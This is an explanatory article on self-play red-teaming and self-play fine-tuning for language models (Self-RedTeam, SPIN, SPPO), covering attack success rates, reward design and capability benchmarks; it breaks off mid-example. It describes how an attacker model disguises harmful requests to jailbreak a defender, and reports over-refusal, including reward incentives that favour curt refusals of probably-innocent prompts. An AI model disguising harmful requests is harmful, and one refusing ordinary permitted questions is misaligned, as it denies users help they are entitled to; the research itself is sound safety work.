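# Self-play fine-tuning for safety and chat behaviour: does training a model against its own attacks preserve general capability?

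## What it means to train a model against its own attacks

Self-play red-teaming is a method of safety training for language models, the programs behind chat assistants. A model, or several copies of it, plays two roles. The attacker writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer or a needless refusal, and the defender answers them. A separate program scores each exchange, and the scores drive the training of both roles. Developers who use the method want a model that refuses harmful requests more reliably and does everything else about as well as before, though the second result is hard to establish.

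### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text. At that stage it will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Two further stages turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example conversations and train the model to reproduce the given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The scores often come from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. Training for reward can change a model a lot, so developers commonly add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

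Both stages can include safety training, through refusals among the SFT examples and a reward that penalizes harmful answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as often being a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

Red-teaming is the search for prompts that get through the gaps in such mechanisms. A jailbreak is the harder case, in which someone takes a harmful request that the model currently refuses and rewords it until the model complies. This definition comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a paper by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere. They searched logs of ordinary people talking to chatbots, none of whom had been instructed to break anything, and found some 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics, which fell into about 5,700 distinct clusters. Some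 were tricks of style or format, and others relied on a borrowed genre or an invented context.

The usual defence is to collect attacks, train the model to refuse them, and repeat when new ones appear. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, the paper behind the self-play method Self-RedTeam, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop leaves both sides out of date. Attackers tune their prompts to a defence that is about to be replaced, and the defender learns only about attacks that already exist.

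There is good evidence that safety training mainly protects a model against the kinds of request its training data covers. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured this using the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without safety examples had an ASR of 71.0% on a set of disguised harmful requests. Adding safety examples made up only of plain, undisguised requests reduced this to 57.5%, and including disguised examples as well reduced it to 1.7%. A model whose safety examples were all disguised still gave harmful answers to 20.8% of plain harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for the model trained on both kinds.

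Updating the attacks during training helps most against attacks of the same kind. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against an algorithm that searches for strings of text likely to set off a harmful answer. Producing one string took twenty minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, so they kept a pool of 180 and adjusted them as the model changed. The algorithm succeeded 5.9% of the time against the finished model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. The training attacks were all of this one type, and the improvement was smaller against attacks that worked on different principles.

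Self-play replaces the pool of attacks with an attacker model that learns. Generating a new attack then takes about as much work as writing a paragraph, and once the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker stops earning reward for it.

### The attacker, the defender and the judge

Suppose the attacker receives a question from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a collection of questions that look dangerous but are not. The question asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The attacker is told to make the question look worse while keeping it innocent, so it writes a message from a flustered office worker who has to kill a Python quietly before the boss comes back.

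Suppose the defender refuses, saying it cannot help anyone hurt an animal. The judge model, a classifier or language model that labels the exchange, records a harmless prompt, a harmless answer and a refusal. Refusing a harmless prompt counts against the defender and in favour of the attacker. If the defender had explained how to close a frozen program, the judge would have recorded no refusal and the defender would have won the point. When the attacker starts from a harmful request, the defender wins by refusing and the attacker wins by getting a harmful answer.

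The training depends on the judge's labels, and judges make mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues tested classifiers used in earlier work and found that many failed on simple but unusual cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal but then supplies the harmful content. Such a mistake makes an evaluation result less accurate, but it does more harm in training, because rewarding the mislabelled answer teaches the model to produce more like it.

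Researchers can also train only one side of the game. Defender-only training uses reinforcement learning to train the defender on a fixed set of prompts. Attacker-only training trains an attacker against a defender that never changes. Both serve as comparisons for testing whether having both sides learn adds anything.

### A second meaning of self-play

Self-play can also mean something quite different. In SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, a model learns to favour the answers in a training set over those that its checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights) from the previous round generated. That checkpoint is the opponent, there is no attacker seeking harmful answers, and the aim is to improve chat.

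Training a model against its own earlier answers aims to improve chat quality, whereas the reward for training it against its own attacks mainly concerns harm and refusal, with chat quality at best a side condition. Evidence that the first kind of self-play improved a model's conversation is therefore not evidence that the second kind will preserve it.

### Why a low attack success rate proves little

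Mazeika and colleagues give the attack success rate a formal definition. For a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ that produces prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and a model $f$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y),$$

where the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Harmless requests appear nowhere in the formula.

Attack success rate alone can rank a model that refuses everything above a useful one. In a hypothetical test of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, one model refuses all 450, so its attack success rate is 0%. A second model gives harmful answers to 10 of the harmful prompts and refuses 10 of the harmless ones, so its attack success rate is 5%. Benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that a model answers, is 0% for the first model and 96% for the second. Refusing a harmless request is called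 over-refusal, and benign compliance falls as over-refusal rises.

Three benchmarks for harm and over-refusal recur in this literature:

- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale*, is a synthetic dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers. It crosses harmful with harmless and plain with disguised, and has separate test sets of disguised prompts, 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless.
- HarmBench holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone, and a classifier that decides whether an answer attempts the behaviour. An incompetent attempt still counts, which keeps safety apart from skill.
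- XSTest has 250 harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, plus 200 harmful ones as a contrast, so that a model which answers everything does not come out on top either.

These numbers are hard to compare between papers unless the settings match. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the scoring methods of earlier work, the length of the generated answers alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. The similarity between the test and the training data also matters. Liu and colleagues take their training prompts from the plain portions of WildJailbreak and test on the disguised portions, so a gain on that benchmark is a gain on prompts fairly similar to those used in training.

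Over-refusal is a real problem. With its original system prompt, Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless XSTest questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it refused as if the question were about illegal drugs. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words.

Liu and colleagues tested a real model that comes close to the invented refuser. It was Llama 3.1 8B trained with LLM-LAT, a defence that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations. Its attack success rate on HarmBench's plain requests was zero, but it complied with only one of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest (0.4%, down from 92.4%). It still complied with 82.4% of the disguised harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. A model from *WildTeaming at Scale* whose safety examples were all harmful shows the opposite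 pattern. It refused 54.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts but only 10.0% of XSTest's harmless questions, close to the 8.8% refused by the model trained on the full mixture. Anyone who ran only one of the two benchmarks would have missed or badly underestimated one of these failures.

### Three kinds of general capability

Training a model against its own attacks can make its answers worse even if it still answers every harmless question. General capability here means performance outside safety, and it has at least three parts, each with its usual benchmark.

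The first capability is knowledge and reasoning. MMLU tests it with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities. The score is the share of questions answered correctly.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which tests a narrow kind of instruction following. Its roughly 500 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as to write more than 400 words or to mention a keyword at least three times. Prompt-level scores give credit only when an answer satisfies every instruction in the prompt, while instruction-level scores count each instruction separately. Each has a strict version and a loose one that forgives small deviations, such as an extra opening line, making four scores in all. Readers need to know which one a paper reports.

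Open-ended chat quality is the hardest to measure because there is no answer key. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares each answer with one from a strong reference model and picks the better. Such judges tend to favour long answers, and in the first version of the test a model could raise its score by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and the length-controlled win rate averages the preferences that remain once length is accounted for. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. Length still affects the score, however. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win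 rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to write, so a change of a point or two is weak evidence of a change in quality.

These capabilities can change independently. In one run, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, with self-play and auxiliary SFT, which is supervised training on ordinary chat examples. Its MMLU score stayed at 0.789 and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 36.9% to 38.1%, but its loose prompt-level score on IFEval fell six points, from 0.804 to 0.743. Whether the run looks harmless, slightly beneficial or harmful therefore depends on the benchmark. The same pattern appears outside safety research. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), careful selection of training examples improved results on knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval.

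MMLU is probably the least sensitive of the three to this kind of training. It tests what a model knows by having it choose among given options, so changes in how the model writes or how closely it follows a requested format may not affect the score. An unchanged MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a chat assistant is as good as it was before the training.

### Preserved compared with what?

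Whether safety data appears to help or hurt chat performance can depend on the baseline. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, the model trained on the full WildJailbreak mixture had a win rate of 74.6% on the first version of AlpacaEval. A model trained on the same general chat data, with no safety examples and the refusals removed, had 75.9%, so the safety data seems to have lowered the win rate slightly. A model trained on the original chat data, refusals included, had 72.7%, and by that comparison the safety data raised the win rate.

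Mazeika and colleagues' attack-trained model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a graded set of multi-turn conversations. They compared this with the 6.5 scored by Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and took it as a sign that general performance had survived. But the Mistral model had gone through entirely different fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the half-point gap comes from the safety training or from other differences. For self-play, the natural baseline is the checkpoint from which training started. Adding a defender-only run would show what the learning attacker contributed.

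Even a clean comparison doesn't show which part of the training preserved the model's capability. The attack-trained model of Mazeika and colleagues also received ordinary chat examples throughout, specifically to keep it useful, and so did the Qwen model with the steady MMLU score. A KL penalty also tends to preserve capability. If a model trained this way keeps its skills, self-play may have been harmless, or it may have done damage that the other parts of the training repaired. A claim that self-play red-teaming preserves general capability therefore needs to specify the measure, the baseline, and the part of the training responsible.

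## Improving chat answers by training against earlier versions of the model

SPIN, the self-play method without an attacker, also has no judge model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* as a way to get more out of a supervised dataset after ordinary SFT on it has stopped helping.

### One iteration of SPIN

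Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had already gone through SFT on a dataset called UltraChat200k. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same dataset, with their answers, and repeated three steps:

1. The current checkpoint, called the opponent, writes an answer to every prompt.
2. A new copy of the model, called the main player, trains on pairs of answers. In each pair the dataset's answer counts as preferred and the opponent's answer as rejected.
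3. The newly trained checkpoint becomes the opponent for the next iteration.

The opponent generates answers meant to pass for the dataset's, and the main player must tell the two apart. It does this without a separate classifier, by giving a dataset answer more probability than the opponent did.

One prompt is a question about how most commuters travel in Southampton. The dataset's answer is buses, with a caveat about having no current data. Zephyr originally answered that 55% of commuters drive and 12% cycle, figures it may well have made up. After training, it gave a general description without percentages.

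Chen and colleagues call the dataset's answers human, but UltraChat's makers generated its dialogues with OpenAI's Turbo models. Although SPIN doesn't need a stronger model to rank answers, the answers the model was trained to imitate in this experiment probably came from a stronger one.

### The loss, with an example

The main player minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y|x)} - \lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'|x)}\right)\right].$$

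Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the dataset's answer and $y'$ the opponent's answer. $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the main player gives the whole answer $y$, and $p_{\theta_t}(y|x)$ is the probability the opponent gives it. The opponent's weights $\theta_t$ stay fixed during the iteration while the main player's weights $\theta$ change. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that scales the two log-ratios. The function $\ell(t) = \log(1+e^{-t})$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so the loss is low when the main player has raised the probability of the dataset's answer relative to that of the opponent's answer.

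In an invented example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the opponent gives the dataset's answer a log-probability of −40 and its own answer −30. At the start the main player is identical to the opponent, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If training moves the main player's log-probabilities to −38 and −34, the value inside $\ell$ becomes $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.6$, and the loss drops to 0.437.

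The dataset's answer is still less probable than the other, with a log-probability of −38 against −34. If training had instead moved the log-probabilities to −41 and −37, the value inside $\ell$ would still be 0.6 and the loss 0.437, but the dataset's answer would be less probable than before training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so a model can reduce it even while good answers become less likely, as long as the log-probabilities of bad answers fall further.

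### Why training should stop at the data distribution

Suppose the opponent already gives every possible answer the same probability as the dataset's distribution does. Then $y$ and $y'$ are two draws from the same distribution, so for every pair that puts some value $d$ inside $\ell$, the swapped pair is equally likely and puts $-d$ there. Because $\ell$ curves upwards, the average of $\ell(d)$ and $\ell(-d)$ is never below $\ell(0)$, the loss when the model is left unchanged. With $d = 0.6$, the average is 0.737, compared with $\ell(0) = 0.693$. No change to the model lowers the expected loss, so training stops.

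Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the model's distribution differs from the dataset's, the model can still lower its loss for some choice of $\lambda$. They describe the fixed target as a limitation of the method because it caps how good the model can become.

A second result gives the size of the step. If an iteration could reach the exact minimum, the new model would satisfy

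$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y|x) \propto p_{\theta_t}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y|x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a single iteration would land on the target. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, so the probability of an answer twice as likely in the data as in the model would be multiplied by 1,024 before normalization, far overshooting the target. With $\lambda = 5$, the factor would be about 1.15. Real training takes small steps and never reaches the exact minimum, but the formula suggests that late iterations need care. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two iterations and raised $\lambda$ (β in their settings) from 0.1 to 5 for the last one.

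### Scores in the original experiment

Over four iterations, which the papers number 0 to 3, Zephyr's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains each time. Most of the rise came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems (26.76 to 38.97), and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (43.73 to 54.90). The gains may have shrunk because training was converging, but the smaller learning rate and larger $\lambda$ would also have shrunk them.

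Two comparisons support SPIN. Another pass of ordinary SFT over UltraChat200k lowered the average to 57.23, so SPIN's gain depended on the contrast with the model's own answers, not just on more exposure to the data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on ranked pairs of answers, brought the same starting model to 61.31 using about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4, and SPIN passed that score at iteration 1.

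The model's chat answers improved while its knowledge declined slightly. By iteration 2, its MT-Bench score had risen from 5.94 to 6.78 and its MMLU score had fallen from 60.92 to 59.93. That one-point loss is small, and Chen and colleagues report no major degradation. The extra pass of SFT lowered MMLU more, to 57.89.

Their sample outputs show a weakness that these averages could hide. For a question about economic growth in the town of Horsham, the dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer that it has no access to the latest data, and it gives no figures. By iteration 2 the model had learned to open with the same disclaimer, but it then cited a consultancy report with growth forecasts to one decimal place.

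### What happened when others ran more iterations

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, reran SPIN for five iterations from the same Zephyr checkpoint, again with 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k. They averaged scores over ten benchmarks instead of six, and their scores for the checkpoint before SPIN also differ, so only the changes from that starting point are comparable.

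| Checkpoint | Average, original | Average, rerun | GSM8K, rerun | MMLU, rerun | IFEval, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | 38.56 | 25.85 | 56.90 | 2.76 |
| Iteration 0 | 60.80 | 40.07 | 30.06 | 56.25 | 8.12 |
| Iteration 1 | 62.12 | 39.84 | 32.47 | 56.86 | 7.95 |
| Iteration 2 | 62.97 | 41.14 | 36.62 | 57.74 | 14.46 |
| Iteration 3 | 63.16 | 40.92 | 33.32 | 55.88 | 22.25 |
| Iteration 4 | not run | 40.62 | 35.54 | 53.59 | 22.88 |

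The rerun's average peaked at iteration 2. Between iterations 2 and 4, instruction following on IFEval rose by more than eight points while MMLU fell by more than four. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also ended below its starting score. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best IFEval score would have chosen the one with the least knowledge. Wang and colleagues do not mention cutting the learning rate late in training or increasing $\lambda$, so the two experiments do not necessarily contradict each other.

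Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to a training signal that vanishes as the opponent improves and its answers come to resemble the dataset's. If the two answers to a prompt are identical, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss is the same for every possible model, so every model is optimal.

That can't be the whole explanation, because an identical pair gives a constant loss, which has no gradient and so doesn't change the model. When only the distributions match, the two answers usually still differ, and the expected loss rises if the model moves away from that match. The finite sample is a more likely source of trouble. With one pair per prompt, a model that has little left to learn can still lower its loss by fitting accidental differences between the two answers.

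Results on a narrower task fit this reading. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies SPIN to writing spreadsheet formulas from plain-language requests, a task that leaves less room for accidental differences than chat does. By the later iterations, 76.1% of the formulas the model generated for training matched the reference exactly, yet accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. On requests from outside the training domain, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over the first four iterations and then stayed within a few tenths of a point.

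The evidence is better for the flaw in the invented example above, where the loss improves although the dataset's answer remains the less probable one. Wang and colleagues found that nearly half the training samples had a higher reward (the scaled log-ratio in the loss) but a lower probability. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, measured the reward of the dataset's answers directly. That reward fell during SPIN training, and the gap between it and the reward of the model's own answers widened only because the latter fell faster.

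Both papers propose a fix. T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, drops the comparison with the previous checkpoint and scores answers by their probability under the current model alone. It also adds a third answer to each prompt, written by the starting model, and trains the model to prefer its recent answers to that one. The model's average score rose at every iteration and reached 43.47, with MMLU at 57.68 and IFEval at 31.08. Without the third answer, the average still reached 41.79 and MMLU stayed at 56.96. Judging by these single runs, the model kept its knowledge mostly because of the changed scoring.

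*SPACE* instead gives each answer its own term in the loss, so the dataset's answer has to become more likely, not just more likely relative to the model's own answer. With this method, Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr was made from, rose from 48.42 to 52.43 on the paper's ten-benchmark average, and its MMLU score rose slightly. In each case, the researchers who proposed the new method also ran the SPIN baseline that it beat.

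SPIN baselines vary a good deal between papers. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* and *SPACE* both ran SPIN on Mistral-7B with 50,000 UltraChat200k prompts, and both report 37.68 on GSM8K for the untrained model, so their tests appear to match. At iteration 1, the SPIN score was 39.67 in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* and 32.85 in *SPACE*, where it then rose to 40.26 and fell back to 34.87. The two runs differed by more than most of the changes from one iteration to the next, so a single SPIN curve is weak evidence about where performance peaks.

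### Replacing the dataset's answers with a judge's preferences

SPIN cannot outgrow the answers it imitates. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, removed them. Their method, SPPO, uses about 60,000 prompts without answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, estimates how often each one would beat the others. The next checkpoint $\pi_{t+1}$ is the model $\pi$ that minimizes

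$$\mathbb{E}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \eta\left(\hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t|x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the previous checkpoint, $\hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t|x)$ is the estimated chance that answer $y$ beats one of that checkpoint's answers, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An answer that wins half the time keeps its probability. One that wins more often should become more probable, and one that loses more often less probable.

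This loss distinguishes the two cases that SPIN's loss treats as equal. When one answer clearly beats another, Wu and colleagues set a target of +½ for the winner's scaled log-ratio and −½ for the loser's. With the earlier numbers and the same scaling of 0.1, moving to −38 and −34 gives a loss of $(0.2-0.5)^2 + (-0.4+0.5)^2 = 0.10$. Moving to −41 and −37, where the good answer loses probability, gives 0.40.

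Wu and colleagues treat training as a game between two models in which the answer the judge prefers wins. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its strategy alone, no other model's answers beat the equilibrium model's more than half the time on average. Their convergence proof applies to the average of the models from all iterations, not to the last checkpoint, and it assumes each update is carried out exactly.

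SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 28.53% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and 38.77% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gains of more than 11 points. Wu and colleagues also report that repeated rounds of DPO, or of a similar method called IPO, tended to lower scores on other benchmarks as the models were tuned towards PairRM's preferences, whereas SPPO's gains were consistent. Chat training can therefore reduce capability even without safety training, and the choice of loss function affects how much.

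Later methods change different parts of this procedure. *S-SPPO* (2026) addresses cases where the winning and losing answers barely differ. It argues that SPPO's preference margins are poorly calibrated, and adjusts them according to how similar the two answers are in meaning.

*RSPO* (2025) adds a weighted regularization term to a squared-error loss like SPPO's, and its convergence proof also covers the regularized game. SPIN and SPPO both measure change from the previous checkpoint, so small shifts can add up over many iterations, and nothing pulls the model back towards its starting point. A regularization term that penalizes KL divergence from the starting model could limit this drift.

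*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) describes eva, a method that changes the prompts. After each full iteration of training, a "creator" estimates how informative each prompt is, samples the more informative ones more often and rewrites them into new prompts. A "solver" answers the new prompts and trains on scores from a reward signal. Of these methods, eva is the closest to an attack-and-defence game, because one role writes prompts for the other. But the creator selects prompts that are useful for training, and no step labels a request as harmful or an answer as a refusal.

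### Why a gain here is no evidence about training on attacks

None of the results above measures safety. The SPIN experiment and its two reruns tested reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following, and the original also tested chat. *FormulaSPIN* tested the accuracy of formulas. SPPO's reported gains are on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench, a harder chat benchmark called Arena-Hard, and a leaderboard of knowledge and reasoning tests. A model could improve on all of these while answering more harmful requests or refusing more harmless ones.

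The reasons for SPIN's gains don't apply to training against attacks either. SPIN's loss directly trains the model to chat better, whereas a defender trained by reinforcement learning on attacks can be rewarded for a curt or clumsy answer. SPIN's proof that training stops once the model matches the data distribution doesn't apply, because an attack game has no fixed set of answers to match and its prompts change as the attacker learns.

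The capability losses don't transfer to attack training either. The four-point fall in MMLU came from a loss function that compares a model's answers with a dataset's, and attack training doesn't have to use one.

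## Setting up the attack-and-defence game

What a model learns from an attack game depends on which prompts the developer supplies and how the developer scores the exchanges. Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, is a convenient example because a single model plays both attacker and defender and the rewards are fairly simple. The method first appeared in a 2025 preprint. The version presented at ICML in 2026 covers more models and gives different figures. For example, Liu and colleagues put the gain in attack diversity at 21.8% in the preprint's abstract and now put it at 17.8%.

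### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of seed prompts, which are short, plain requests from WildJailbreak. Half are harmful, and the other half are harmless but similar in form. For example, a request for a program that deletes government files has a counterpart asking for one that reads public government files.

The model plays the attacker for half of the harmful seeds and half of the harmless ones. Its prompt includes the seed and an instruction to write a more complex version with the same intent. The attacker should hide the purpose of a harmful seed while still requesting the harmful thing, and make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it innocent. The remaining seeds go to the defender unchanged.

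The same model then takes the defender's role and answers every prompt. It sees the prompt but not the original seed or the attacker's instructions.

The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It gives each exchange three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. A formula turns these labels into a reward for each role. The training algorithm then uses the attacker's and defender's turns together to update one shared set of weights. Only the instructions determine which role the model plays. The updated model generates the next batch of attacks, so the defender never trains on attacks from a model more than one step old.

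### Why half of the seeds are harmless and half skip the attacker

If every seed were harmful, a defender could get the highest possible reward by refusing everything. Including harmless seeds lowers the reward for that strategy. Rewriting some of them to sound suspicious makes the task harder, because the defender can no longer treat tone as a sign of harm.

The resulting mix has four equal parts: plain harmful prompts, rewritten harmful prompts, plain harmless prompts and rewritten harmless prompts. With 26,000 seeds in the training set, each part holds 6,500. Liu and colleagues use this mix to give the defender balanced practice on plain and rewritten requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* supports this choice, since the model whose safety examples were all disguised still answered a fifth of plain harmful requests.

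*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains an attacker and a defender together, and it uses a similar balance. Each defender batch is half adversarial and half benign, and the defender's reward weights safety and helpfulness equally.

### The reward formulas

The defender's reward in Self-RedTeam has three terms. The harm term depends only on the answer:

$$R_{D,\text{harm}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if the answer is harmless} \\ -r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if the answer is harmful} \end{cases}$$

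The refusal term depends on whether refusing was the right response to the prompt:

$$R_{D,\text{refusal}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if the prompt is harmful and the defender refuses} \\ +r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if the prompt is harmless and the defender does not refuse} \\ -r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The judge labels the prompt the defender received, not the seed it came from, so if the attacker turns a harmful seed into an innocent question, the defender should answer the question.

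The format term, $R_{\text{format}}$, rewards each player for writing its reasoning and its public answer in the required separate marked sections. A player gets $+r_{\text{format}}$ if a program can separate the two and $-r_{\text{format}}$ if it can't.

The attacker's harm and refusal rewards are the defender's with the sign reversed. The attacker also has its own format term and a term for revision faithfulness:

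$$R_{A,\text{revision}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{revision}} & \text{if the seed and the rewrite are both harmful or both harmless} \\ -r_{\text{revision}} & \text{if they differ} \end{cases}$$

The totals are

$$R_D = R_{D,\text{harm}} + R_{D,\text{refusal}} + R_{D,\text{format}}$$

$$R_A = -R_{D,\text{harm}} - R_{D,\text{refusal}} + R_{A,\text{format}} + R_{A,\text{revision}}$$

The harm and refusal terms are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, but the format and revision terms are not, because both players can earn the format reward at once.

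### What each answer earns

Liu and colleagues give the four reward sizes only as symbols, so anyone repeating the training would have to take the values from the released code. For illustration, we can set $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ to 1 and leave out the format and revision terms.

| Prompt | Answer | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
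| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer that is not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that always refuses gets a reward of 2 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 1. A model that refuses only the harmful prompts gets 2 every time. A model that complies with everything gets −2 and 2 equally often, for an average of 0. The reward therefore favours refusing only harmful prompts over refusing everything, but refusing everything still gets a higher average reward than complying with everything.

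The reward gap between a model that always refuses and one that refuses only harmful prompts comes entirely from the refusal term. If a share $b$ of the prompts is harmless, the gap is $2b \times r_{\text{refusal}}$. With no harmless prompts, the gap is zero whatever the sizes of the rewards.

The relative sizes of the rewards also matter. *MAGIC* (2026), a related method that co-evolves attacker and defender, sets its harm reward to 1.0 and its refusal and format rewards to 0.5. In Self-RedTeam's formulas, again leaving out format, those values would give a model that always refuses an average of 1.0 and a perfect discriminator 1.5. The refuser would then earn two-thirds of the maximum instead of half, and would get +0.5 even for refusing a harmless prompt.

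A defender often can't tell whether a prompt is harmful. Suppose a type of prompt is harmful with probability $p$. With both main rewards at 1, refusing earns $2p$ on average. Answering in full, which produces a harmful answer whenever the prompt is harmful, earns $2 - 4p$. Refusing earns more once $p$ exceeds one third, so the defender should refuse many prompts that are probably innocent. With the values from *MAGIC*, the threshold falls to one quarter.

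A cautious answer that gives some help but nothing harmful earns $2 - 2p$, which beats both alternatives when $p$ is between zero and one half. Above one half, refusing earns more, and the difference reaches 2 points when a prompt is plainly harmful. For example, if someone asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, the most useful reply might discuss trust and where to find counselling. That reply earns 0 unless the judge counts it as a refusal, while a curt refusal earns 2. Other reward designs try to correct this.

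On a harmless prompt, any response that is neither harmful nor a refusal earns a reward of 2, whether it is a vague sentence or a careful explanation. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game reward alone produced very safe models that rarely over-refused but could lose conversational quality, so their main method adds auxiliary SFT.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

The training algorithm needs to know how much more or less probable to make each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step. Liu and colleagues use REINFORCE++, which works without a second network to predict rewards. It gives each token an advantage, a number that is positive for tokens to encourage and negative for tokens to discourage. For player $P$ and token $t$ in a turn that ends at token $T$, the advantage starts as

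$$A_{P,t} = R_P - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(i).$$

$R_P$ is the player's reward for the whole turn, so it is the same for every token in the turn. $\mathrm{KL}(i)$ is the model's drift from the reference model at token $i$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.01. The sum runs from the current token to the end because a token can't influence the tokens before it.

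For a hypothetical answer of 200 tokens with an average KL of 0.05 per token, the sum at the first token is 10 and the penalty is 0.1. This is small compared with the 2 points that separate a correct refusal from a safe partial answer. For an answer of 2,000 tokens with the same average KL, the penalty at the first token would be 1.0. A longer answer therefore incurs a larger penalty for the same drift per token, which could somewhat favour shorter answers.

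Self-RedTeam uses the starting checkpoint as its reference model so, unlike SPIN and SPPO, it pulls the model back toward that checkpoint during training. At this coefficient, the pull is probably weak for short answers.

The algorithm then normalizes the advantages separately for each role:

$$A_{P,t}^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_{P,t} - \mathrm{mean}(A_P)}{\mathrm{std}(A_P) + \epsilon_{\text{std}}},$$

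where the mean and the standard deviation cover only that role's tokens in the batch, and $\epsilon_{\text{std}}$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Liu and colleagues found the separate normalization particularly important for good performance.

For example, suppose the attacker sends ten harmful prompts late in training, and the defender refuses nine and gives a harmful answer to one. Ignore the KL penalty and the smaller reward terms, and treat all turns as equally long. The defender gets a reward of 2 nine times and −2 once, and the attacker gets the opposite reward each time.

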